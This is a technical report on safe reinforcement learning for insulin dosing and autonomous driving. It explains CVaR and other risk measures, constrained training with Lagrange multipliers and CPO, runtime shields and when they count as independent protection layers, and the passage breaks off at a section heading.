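# Risk-aware objectives and constrained optimisation as security layers for learning systems in health care and transport

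## Why a good average is not enough when a learned system doses or drives

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. Researchers have applied it to board games, energy storage and robot control, and also to drug dosing and driving, where a bad decision can injure someone. Training usually aims to maximise the average reward, but a good average can hide a rare and severe outcome, such as one collision in a thousand trips. The field of safe reinforcement learning studies how to limit such outcomes.

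### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The situation then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers so that the agent collects more reward. The return is the total reward over one episode, such as a trip or a hospital stay.

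Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained an agent to cross a simulated junction without traffic lights. The state includes the car's position, speed and heading, its distance from the nearest vehicle and from the edge of the road, and the relative positions and speeds of the cars around it. The policy sets an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second. The reward is 50 for arriving and −50 for a collision, with smaller terms at every step for keeping to the planned path, steering smoothly and staying clear of other vehicles. Like most researchers in the field, they discount later rewards, here by 1% per step, so an arrival ten seconds ahead counts for about 18 instead of 50.

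A dosing agent also has a state, actions and a reward. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) presents a simulator of people with diabetes. The state consists of 14 quantities drawn from glucose readings, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body. Each action is a recommendation to inject insulin or to eat, which the simulated patient may ignore. Insulin works slowly, so a dose that looks harmless now can add to an earlier one and push glucose dangerously low later. The reward therefore depends on the glucose levels predicted for the next two hours, and it penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose because low glucose is more acutely dangerous.

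Kwon and colleagues also keep a second score, the cost, which counts harm or rule-breaking separately from reward. A cost limit sets the largest expected cost that a policy may incur. If harm were only deducted from the reward, enough reward earned elsewhere could offset it.

An agent can learn by acting and then adjusting its policy to the result, but this requires it to try actions whose effects it does not yet know. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, warns that such exploration can end in catastrophic failure while the system is still learning.

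Developers let the agent make its early mistakes in a simulator. Kwon and colleagues point out that retraining a system by trial and error on patients would be unethical.

An agent can instead learn from past records of what clinicians or drivers did. Training this way harms nobody, but the records show only the outcomes of actions that people chose. If doctors never gave a high dose to patients with failing kidneys, the agent has to estimate the effect of that dose on them without data.

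With either method, the conditions of use can differ from those of training, which researchers call distribution shift. Li and colleagues create it in one of their tests by raising traffic from 20 to 30 vehicles per kilometre. In the diabetes simulator, it comes from differences in how patients absorb, respond to and clear insulin, which the agent cannot observe directly. Kwon and colleagues therefore call the guarantees of constrained training "distribution-dependent", meaning that a policy that stays within its cost limit on the training patients may exceed it on others.

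### The junction example

Suppose that a car has to turn across traffic at a junction without lights, and that developers can choose between two policies. (The numbers are invented.) Policy A pulls out into narrow gaps. It earns 10 on 99.9% of trips, and on the remaining 0.1% it collides and loses 1,000. Policy B waits for a wide gap and always earns 8. Their average returns are:

- Policy A: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99
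- Policy B: 8

Training for average return therefore favours A. Over a million trips, A would cause about 1,000 collisions and B none.

Testing may not reveal the problem. A has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test trips without a collision, and developers would need roughly 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An agent that rarely collides also has few collisions to learn from during training.

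One remedy is to raise the penalty. If a collision lost more than 1,990 instead of 1,000, B would have the higher average. An average can therefore rank the two policies sensibly, provided that someone has set the right penalty and that the estimated collision rate is correct. Distribution shift can make that estimate wrong. If heavier traffic doubled A's collision rate to 0.2%, its average return would fall to 7.98, just below B's, but a policy trained in the lighter traffic would continue to pull out.

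### Three places to limit harm

Developers can change the objective, add a constraint during training, or add a filter at runtime. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers all three in one chapter on safe reinforcement learning, but they act on different things and at different times.

The objective is the quantity that training maximises. A risk-sensitive objective gives bad outcomes more weight than the average does. For example, it may score a policy on its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The objective affects behaviour only by changing which policy training produces.

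A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) leaves the reward unchanged and adds a constraint that limits the expected cost. If each collision has a cost of 1, policy A has an expected cost of 0.001 per trip, so a limit of 0.0005 rules it out however much reward it collects. Like the objective, the constraint shapes the policy during training.

A runtime filter, which many papers call a shield, works on individual actions while the policy is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes this approach as separating policy optimisation from constraint enforcement, with a mechanism that examines each proposed action and may suppress it, replace it or make it less likely. At the junction, policy A might propose pulling out in front of an approaching van, and the filter would brake instead. Some developers also run the filter during training so that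 the policy learns with it in place.

Many systems combine these measures, which makes their results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues train with a CVaR objective and also pass every action through a filter. If such a system collides less often than a conventional one, the improvement could come from the objective, the filter or some other difference between the two. To find the cause, researchers need to run further experiments that remove one part at a time.

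### What counts as a protection layer

Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long had to decide how far they can rely on a safeguard. *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a safety system as one that responds to a fault to protect against a radiological consequence. It compares such a system to the net under a tightrope walker. Removing the net does not interfere with the walk, and its absence matters only if the walker falls.

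Above all, a safeguard must not fail together with the thing it protects. If a safety system is part of the control system whose failure starts the accident, one fault can both cause the danger and disable the protection. ONR tells its inspectors to allow "no credit" for such a safety system unless the operator can show that the dependency does no harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) likewise requires plants to separate protection systems from control systems. For chemical plants, the consultancy Primatech lists seven attributes that the Center for Chemical Process Safety proposes for an independent protection layer, including independence, auditability, access security and control over later changes.

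Safeguards add less protection when they tend to fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. At the junction, a filter that misses one dangerous move in ten would cut policy A's collisions from one in 1,000 trips to one in 10,000, if its misses are independent of A's mistakes. But if the filter and the policy overlook the same motorcycles, that gain could disappear.

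Neither a risk-sensitive objective nor a training constraint can meet this test. After training, each remains only as an influence on the policy's network. Engineers cannot remove that influence to see whether the system still works, or test it separately, and an input that makes the network fail can also defeat any caution it has learned. Both measures may still be worth having because, in the nuclear guide's terms, they can reduce how often a fault places a demand on the safety system, but responding to the fault is a separate function.

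A runtime filter can meet the test, but only if it is designed to. The filter in the diabetes study has a fixed rule that blocks all insulin and calls for carbohydrate when glucose drops below 60 mg/dL, whatever the policy proposes or any model predicts. This is close to what a nuclear inspector would recognise as a safety system. But if the rule and the policy rely on the same glucose monitor, a reading that is too high will cause both to err.

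Other filters depend more on learning. *RECREG* (2026) trains the filter's backup policy alongside the policy it backs up, and its proof of safety assumes that the filter can correctly check which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces hand-designed constraints with a network that predicts whether the system will stay safe over the coming steps. A situation missing from the training data could cause both the policy and this type of filter to fail.

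Li and colleagues' filter is tied more directly to the policy. Five networks estimate the returns of the policy's actions, and the filter measures uncertainty from their disagreement and the spread of their predictions. It loosens its constraint when uncertainty is below the 95th percentile and tightens it above that point, because fixed, cautious constraints can make a car brake too early and yield too often. But if all five networks share the same error, uncertainty will look low and the filter will loosen when the car most needs a tight constraint.

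For safety systems that use complex technology, ONR also generally bars operators from claiming a failure rate below about three in every ten demands, unless they can justify a better figure. Nuclear rules do not bind the makers of cars or insulin pumps, but if the same default applied to a neural-network filter, its makers could claim only that it cuts policy A's collisions from ten to three in every 10,000 trips.

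Machine-learning researchers use the word "layer" much more loosely. Two of the methods compared in the junction study are called the Quadratic Programming Safety Layer and the Unrolling Safety Layer because they correct actions, not because they have been tested for independence. Dung and Mai describe training techniques as stacked layers, and tentatively conclude that many of them can fail in the same ways. A risk-sensitive objective or a training constraint is a layer only in this loose sense, as one of several measures that may reduce harm.

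### Accidents and attacks

"Security layer" is an even looser term, because safety and security deal with different threats. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but a forger can alter the message and compute a matching checksum. Guarding against forgery requires an authentication code that depends on a secret key.

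A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues describe a vehicle that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical system that resists data theft but harms patients through biased decisions. They also note that people use the two terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, for example, counts malicious use as a safety problem.

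Regulators distinguish between safety and security risks. In its guidance on medical device cybersecurity, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates security risk management from safety risk management, partly because the possible harms and the factors assessed may differ. According to Cybermed's *Complete Guide to FDA Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, the agency also holds that historical data cannot show how likely a cybersecurity incident is. The European Commission's summary of *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act lists resilience to errors and faults separately from measures against attacks such as poisoned training data.

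In the junction example, policy A's collision rate of 0.1% describes ordinary traffic. An attacker who learns which situations make A collide can create them on purpose, and the rate then depends on how often the attacker tries. An objective that weighs the worst outcomes in the training data gives no weight to an attack missing from that data, and a limit on expected cost relies on the same data. A runtime filter may stop the unsafe action, unless the attacker can also deceive the filter or switch it off. The chemical industry's list includes access security for this reason, and ONR asks for evidence of the means that prevent unauthorised access to a safety system.

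## Training on the worst outcomes

Training for average return favours policy A at the junction, despite its collisions. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) places risk-sensitive objectives between two older traditions in control engineering, one that judges a system by its average outcome and one that judges it by its worst. Planning for the worst case has worked well in aerospace, but it needs firm bounds on what can go wrong and may produce a policy too cautious to use. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) notes that a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

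### Measures of risk

Write Z for the return of one episode. A risk measure condenses the whole distribution of Z into one number, and here a higher number is always better. The symbol α stands for the fraction of outcomes that count as the bad tail. (Conventions vary. Papers that measure losses flip the signs, and some write 1 − α for the same fraction.)

Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the tail. With α at 1%, policy A has a VaR of 10, because only 0.1% of its trips involve a collision and the trip at the edge of the worst 1% is an ordinary one. Policy B has a VaR of 8. VaR therefore ranks A higher, and would do so even if a collision lost a million instead of 1,000.

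CVaR averages everything in the tail. The worst 1% of A's trips contains one collision for every nine ordinary trips, so A's CVaR is 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91, while B still scores 8. For any α from 0.1% to 100%, A's CVaR is 10 − 1.01/α, which is less than 8 whenever α is below about 0.505. Even developers who average over the worst half of trips would therefore choose B. At α = 1, CVaR equals the plain average, and as α shrinks, it approaches the worst case.

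Mean-variance subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average return. Entropic risk weights large losses disproportionately by applying an exponential to each return, and the parameter β sets how strongly. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is related to entropic risk, but it takes a tail fraction α and finds β by optimisation. The values of λ and β in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | Formula | Policy A | Policy B | Coherent? |
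|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[Z] | 8.99 | 8 | Yes |
| VaR, α = 1% | smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α | 10 | 8 | No |
| CVaR, α = 1% | average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α | −91 | 8 | Yes |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.01 | E[Z] − λ · Var[Z] | −1.2 | 8 | No |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βZ)] | −313 | 8 | No |
| EVaR, α = 1% | maximum over β > 0 of −(1/β) · ln(E[exp(−βZ)]/α) | −746 | 8 | Yes |

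Coherence is a standard from finance for risk measures, and it has four conditions. A policy that does at least as well as another in every circumstance must not count as riskier (monotonicity). Adding a fixed bonus or charge to every outcome must shift the risk score by that amount (translation invariance). Multiplying every outcome by a positive constant must multiply the score by the same constant (positive homogeneity). The risk of two activities together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity). The review *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists CVaR and EVaR as coherent and VaR as not coherent.

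To explain why robots should meet such conditions, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes the owner of a robot car deposit enough money to cover its possible accidents. It would be absurd for the agency to demand a larger deposit for a car whose accidents cost less than its rival's in both sun and rain. Banks have faced the same question of how to measure risk, and in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

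*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) warns that using measures without these properties can lead to misjudging risk. In the junction example, one trip by policy A has a 1% VaR of 10. Eleven independent trips have a 1.1% chance of at least one collision, so the VaR of their total is −900, even though the VaRs of the individual trips add up to 110. An operator who checked only the VaR of each trip would miss the danger to the fleet.

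A mean-variance objective can penalise a policy for good outcomes. Suppose a third policy earns 8 on half its trips and 20 on the others. It never does worse than B, but with λ = 0.2 it scores 14 − 0.2 × 36 = 6.8 and ranks below B.

Entropic risk depends on the units of reward. With β = 0.001, policy A scores 8.26 and beats B. If the developers multiply every reward by ten without adjusting β, A's score falls to about −3,132 while B's rises to 80.

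Coherence matters less in some settings than in others. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are measured in money, whereas a designer makes up the points in a dosing agent's reward. They also accept that a limit on the probability of a bad event, which is similar to VaR, suits harms that either happen or do not, such as a collision. Such a limit works less well when some collisions are much worse than others.

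A small change in probability can also change VaR sharply. At α = 0.1%, policy A has a VaR of −1,000 if its collision rate is 0.1%, but 10 if the rate is 0.099%. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) reduces such jumps by averaging the quantiles just below the target level. Averaging all the quantiles from the target level down to zero gives CVaR.

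### What CVaR protects against

CVaR has a second definition, its dual form, which makes clear what kind of error it guards against. Imagine an adversary who can multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor between 0 and 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. CVaR is the lowest average return that this adversary can bring about:

CVaR = minimum of E[ξZ] over all weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

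At α = 1%, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 100. It raises policy A's chance of a collision from 0.1% to 10%, which leaves 90% for ordinary trips, and the average is again 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91.

The choice of α is therefore an assumption about how badly the developers may have misjudged the probabilities. If no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely in reality as in the model, the policy's true average cannot fall below its CVaR. At α = 50% the factor is 2, and A's CVaR is 7.98, the same as its average return when heavier traffic doubled its collision rate.

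CVaR does not protect against harms to which the model assigns zero probability. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that multiplication affects only events with a nonzero probability. If a simulator contains no cyclists, the chance of hitting one stays zero at every α. At α = 1%, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 100, so a hazard that the model puts at one in ten million counts as at most one in 100,000. The adversary also cannot make an outcome worse, so if the reward gives a fatal collision the same penalty as a scraped bumper, CVaR will do the same at every α.

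EVaR instead limits the overall distance between the old probabilities and the adversary's new ones. At α = 1%, the adversary can set the chance of a collision as high as about 75%, which is why EVaR gives policy A such a low score. EVaR also keeps the probability of impossible events at zero.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) considers an adversary who can also move probability to outcomes missing from the data, with limits on how much probability moves and how far. In practice, the method adds a safety margin to the estimated tail cost in each situation, and the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated visits to that situation. If a hazard is missing from the simulator, longer simulation shrinks the margin but does not reveal the hazard.

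### Training with a distributional critic

To improve its CVaR, an agent needs an estimate of the bad tail for each action it might take. Many agents learn with the help of a critic, a second network that scores actions during training. A conventional critic predicts only the average return. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles, where the 1% quantile is the return that 1% of outcomes fall below. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the procedure for costs. For returns, where the bad tail is the low one, it works like this:

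1. The agent acts, and the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. The program takes the critic's quantiles for the next state, discounts them and adds the reward. This produces a set of target returns for the original action.
3. It compares the critic's present quantiles with these targets and adjusts the network to reduce a lopsided error. For the quantile at level k, an overestimate has weight 1 − k and an underestimate has weight k. At the 1% level, overestimates therefore count 99 times as much, which pushes the prediction down until only about 1% of the targets lie below it.
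4. It averages the quantiles in the lowest fraction α to estimate the action's CVaR.
5. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher estimate, and the cycle starts again.

A critic with too few quantiles can miss rare collisions. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, space the quantiles evenly, so the lowest of 100 sits at the 0.5% level. Policy A's return at that level is still 10, so even a perfectly trained critic would put its CVaR at 10 instead of −91. With 1,000 quantiles, ten fall in the worst 1%. One is −1,000 and the other nine are 10, so their average is −91. But the critic can learn the −1,000 quantile only from the rare trips that end in a collision.

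### Plans that change halfway

A deeper flaw in the procedure is that step 5 recalculates the CVaR in each state, which can favour different actions from the CVaR of the whole episode. Developers usually care about the whole-episode measure, which researchers call static CVaR.

Lim and Malik demonstrate this with a small decision problem, to which this report adds numbers. An agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first attempt and earning 1. If it fails, it can settle for a certain 0.01 or try again, with a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of earning nothing. Judged from the start by CVaR at α = 5%, planning to try again is much better. Both attempts fail in only 1% of episodes, so four-fifths of the worst 5% are successes and the CVaR is 0.8. Planning to settle gives a CVaR of 0.01, because 10% of episodes earn 0.01 and the worst 5% all fall among them.

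After a first failure, the second attempt has a 10% chance of earning nothing, so the worst 5% of outcomes all earn nothing. Trying again now has a CVaR of 0, compared with 0.01 for settling. An agent that recalculates at this point abandons the plan that was best at the start, a problem known as time inconsistency.

Lim and Malik prove that using a distributional critic to pick the action with the best CVaR in each state can miss the best policy for the whole episode, even when that policy is simple. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) notes that methods with a separate policy network use a similar rule. An agent trained "with CVaR" may therefore not have maximised the CVaR of its return. If it collides less often than a conventional agent, the training procedure made some difference, but not necessarily by improving CVaR.

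An agent must remember its past rewards to follow the best plan. Lim and Malik explain that it can take more risk after collecting a large reward, and less after a poor start. This is reasonable for an investor but awkward in a hospital, where two patients with identical readings could receive different doses because one had a better week.

Nested risk measures remove the inconsistency. They apply CVaR at every step to the immediate reward plus the CVaR of what follows, so the agent never has a reason to revise its plan. However, the resulting number is hard to interpret, because it is not the average over any particular fraction of episodes. In the dual form, the adversary can increase probabilities by a further factor of up to 1/α at each step. At α = 1%, two steps allow a factor of up to 10,000, and the driving agent at the junction takes ten steps a second. Muni, Taboga and colleagues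 (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that nested measures often lead to overly conservative behaviour, although Lim and Malik construct a case in which nested CVaR is too optimistic.

Entropic risk is consistent over time, as Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues observe, but it is not coherent. Mean-variance is not coherent either, and it is generally inconsistent over time.

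Another response is to fix the plan at the start and keep to it. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a study of financial risk, calls this precommitment. It cites a 2016 result by Godin that such a plan can be consistent if α changes over time. In the two-attempt example, the right level after a failure is 50%, because the worst 5% of all episodes make up half of the 10% in which the first attempt fails. At 50%, trying again scores 0.8 and the agent keeps to its plan. But the sequence of levels is hard to derive in larger problems.

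*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) uses an idea from economics, treating the agent's present and future selves as players in a game. Training looks for a policy that none of them would benefit from changing. In the example this means settling for 0.01, so the agent is reliable but does worse than it could have.

### Calculations that overstate safety

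Dynamic programming solves a long decision problem by working backwards, scoring each state using only the scores of the states that can follow it. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a way to apply it to static CVaR. Their method adds a risk level to the state, starting at α. At each step the adversary of the dual form divides extra probability among the next states, and the risk level in each state changes in proportion. The method seemed to offer the best policy for every α in a single run, and many papers built on it.

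In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved that the decomposition can fail however finely the program divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it always receives 10. In the other it can take a guaranteed 0 or gamble on a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. At α = 50%, gambling gives a CVaR of −14 and taking the 0 gives a CVaR of 0. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

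The error arises because the decomposition lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has chosen the probabilities, an advantage it will not have in use. In the real problem, the agent first commits to a policy, and the adversary then chooses the most harmful probabilities for that policy.

Godbout and Durand traced the fault further, to the fact that a policy that chooses its actions by risk level may need two different risk levels in the same state, in which case no consistent set of levels exists. They proved that the reported value is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found a decision problem in which starting risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with the same risk level, but each requires a different action. No algorithm can therefore produce a single policy of this type that is best at every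 starting level, and they advise developers to train for the particular level they need.

The decomposition still gives the right answer for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. Hau and colleagues show that a similar method works for VaR, but the version they examined for EVaR is wrong even when the policy is fixed. Hau and colleagues name motion planning for automated vehicles among the affected applications. A developer can catch the error by running the finished policy on many new simulated episodes and averaging the worst results, instead of relying on the value calculated in training.

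### Keeping a running total

A sound method has existed since 2011, when Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott added the return collected so far to the state. It uses a third formula for CVaR:

CVaR = maximum over s of { s − E[max(s − Z, 0)]/α }

Here s is a target return, and max(s − Z, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which an episode falls short of the target. Once s is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall, which is an ordinary average. In the two-attempt example, the target is 1. After a failure, trying again leaves an expected shortfall of 0.1 and settling leaves 0.99, so the agent tries again as planned.

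Researchers long regarded this method as impractical because the running total can take any value, which makes the set of states enormous, and because the agent receives its only learning signal at the end of the episode. Muni and colleagues also point out that, for the bounded scores programs normally use, the standard update converges to zero in every state and so gives no basis for choosing an action.

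They fix this by giving the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the shortfall. They proved that the update then converges to the correct solution from any bounded starting point. In their test, a simulated robot crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per crater. As α fell, the robot increasingly took a longer route and entered fewer craters, and at small α it achieved a better CVaR than a policy trained to optimise the average. Only the risk level differed between these runs, so the change in behaviour can be attributed to the objective.

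A single run covers every α, because the agent can begin with a different target for each. This does not conflict with Godbout and Durand's impossibility result, which concerns policies that track a risk level instead of a running total. But Muni and colleagues stored their scores in a table with 5,000 values of the running total, and have not yet tested the method with a neural network. Their error bound also grows in proportion to 1/α, so a 1% tail needs a grid a hundred times finer than the plain average does for the same guarantee.

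Lim and Malik build the running total of rewards into a distributional critic. The agent chooses its first action by CVaR, sets the target at the edge of the tail, and lowers the target as rewards arrive. They show that the best policy is a stable point of training under certain conditions, including that the policy depends only on the current state. Whether training that starts from a different policy reaches that point is an open question.

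### The cost of a small tail

The most direct way to train on CVaR, which needs no critic, is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to improve them. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that this makes learning less efficient by a factor of 1/α, or a hundredfold when α is 1%. At the junction, a batch of 1,000 trips by policy A then leaves ten to learn from. On average one of these is a collision, but about 37% of batches contain no collisions, and in those even A's worst trips earn more than B's.

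Guarantees require even more sampling. Zhang and colleagues study a planner that simulates many possible futures. The number of simulations their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the tail fraction, so moving from a 5% tail to a 1% tail multiplies it by 25. For a 1% tail, a single type of cost, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 15 million visits to each decision point. Fewer visits may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

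Discarding the good episodes can also stop learning, an effect that Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". In their test maze, the short path to the goal passes through a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and deducts an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The long path is safe and has the best CVaR. Early in training, as many as 90% of episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard, and all of these earn the same low return. The worst 5% of episodes therefore have identical returns, which provide no basis for distinguishing better actions from worse ones, and the program discards any episode in which it finds the long path.

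Greenberg and colleagues propose two remedies. They begin training with α = 1 and lower it gradually, so that the agent first learns from its successes. They also make difficult conditions, such as an expensive guard, more frequent in training and correct for this in the calculation. In a maze, a driving task and a resource-allocation task, an agent trained with both changes learned faster than one trained with the standard method, and its average return and CVaR were higher. The second remedy requires control over the training conditions. Developers have that control in a simulator, but not with a hospital's past records, which contain only the severe cases that occurred. The second remedy also complicates comparisons with conventional agents, since an agent may do better simply because it has practised on more hazards.

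*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (November 2026) addresses the same blindness in a narrower class of problems, where the agent decides only when to stop. Its training signal includes the rewards for stopping at other times, so successful episodes still contribute. The paper's theorem guarantees progress towards a policy that small changes cannot improve, though it may not be the best policy. Driving and dosing involve many more choices than when to stop, so the method does not transfer to them directly.

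Caution can also prevent an agent from discovering the safe option. McCarthy and colleagues trained an agent in a similar maze to keep the CVaR of its costs within a limit. When the guard appeared rarely enough, the agent took neither path. They attribute this to the agent exploring too timidly because it overestimated the cost of the long path. They added a second policy, used only to gather experience, based on the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost wherever the estimates are uncertain. The agent then found the long path, but this kind of exploration is suitable only for a simulator.

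## Training under a limit on expected harm

A risk-sensitive objective lets developers choose how much weight to give bad outcomes, but they cannot tell in advance how many collisions the trained car will cause. With a constraint, they first set the amount of harm they will accept. The training algorithm then searches for the policy that earns the highest return without exceeding that limit.

### The constrained decision problem

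Researchers usually state the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Besides the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, a CMDP specifies a distribution of starting states, the probability of each next state, and one or more costs, each with its own limit. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. With a single cost, the problem is:

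maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming solves small problems of this kind when the probabilities are known. Driving and dosing involve too many states for that, and nobody knows the exact probabilities, so developers train a neural network and accept an approximate solution.

Researchers usually discount costs in the same way as rewards, which can loosen the limit. At the junction study's rate, a collision ten seconds into a trip counts as about 0.37 of a collision. If all of policy A's collisions happened at that point, its expected cost would be about 0.00037, so it would meet a limit of 0.0005 despite colliding on 0.1% of trips. Costs in the examples below are undiscounted.

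### Adjusting the price of harm

The most common training method turns the limit into a price. The Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is the price per unit of cost, and the Lagrangian combines return and cost in one score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Primal-dual training adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) in turn:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the program estimates the policy's expected return and expected cost.
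2. The program improves the policy on return minus λ times cost.
3. It adds to λ a step size multiplied by the excess, J_C(π) − d. The price therefore rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, though never to less than zero.
4. The cycle repeats with the new policy and the new price.

Step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward, so developers can convert an existing training program with few changes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out.

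Suppose the developers at the junction limit collisions to 0.05% of trips, so d is 0.0005. Using policy A on every trip would earn 8.99 on average but break the limit, and policy B would earn 8 with no collisions. The best solution is to pick A or B with equal probability at the start of each trip. This gives an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, exactly the limit, and an average return of 8.495.

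At a price of λ, policy A is worth 8.99 − 0.001λ and policy B is worth 8. The two are equal when λ is 990. Below that price the agent prefers A, and above it the agent prefers B. (A collision already loses 1,000 points, and adding 990 gives the break-even penalty of 1,990 from the original example.)

Training finds this penalty weight, λ, by trial. For simplicity, this example uses a step size of 100,000 and each policy's exact expected harm. λ starts at zero and rises by 50 in each round that the agent uses A. After 20 rounds it reaches 1,000 and the agent switches to B. Expected harm is now below the limit, so λ falls to 950 and the agent returns to A. The agent then alternates, using each policy half the time. With smaller steps, λ settles closer to 990.

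A real program has to estimate the cost from observed collisions. After each batch in which policy A happens not to collide, λ falls by 50 even though it should have risen.

The developers have now permitted an average of up to 500 collisions per million trips. The limit does not cap the risk of a single trip. When the random choice falls on A, the passenger faces a risk of 0.1%, twice the stated figure. A company could comply by installing A in half its cars and B in the rest, so that some passengers always ride with the riskier policy. A third policy that waited for medium-sized gaps might meet the limit without randomising, but the constraint does not require the agent to look for one.

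### Constrained policy optimisation

In the example, the agent exceeds the limit for 20 rounds before the price takes effect. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to stay close to the limit after every update. Each update works as follows:

1. The agent runs episodes with its present policy, and the program estimates how small changes to the network would affect return and cost.
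2. The program looks for the change with the best estimated return that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. The new policy must also stay within a set distance δ of the old one, because the estimates become unreliable further away. This permitted zone is called the trust region.
3. It calculates the multiplier afresh, instead of carrying over a price from earlier rounds.
4. It checks the proposed change against the sampled episodes and shrinks the change if necessary. If no change within the trust region can meet the limit, the program ignores return for that round and only reduces cost.

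Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action in place of the old policy. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. To guarantee that the collision rate exceeds its limit by no more than 0.0005, ε would have to be below about 0.0000004. The theorem explains why small updates are safer, but it does not give developers a usable upper limit on collisions.

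In the experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a circle wider than a permitted zone, or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit throughout training. Primal-dual training usually met the limit by the end but often exceeded it earlier. A four-legged robot, for example, stayed within the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose too fast for the multiplier's updates to keep up. For the simplest robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could reduce the return substantially. Achiam and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of trust region, so the difference probably comes from how each one sets its multiplier.

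To create a safety margin, they also trained a model to predict whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added its prediction to the cost. The margin almost fully made up for CPO's approximation errors. Developers therefore need to know whether the margin was used before they credit CPO with a low violation rate.

### Steadier multipliers

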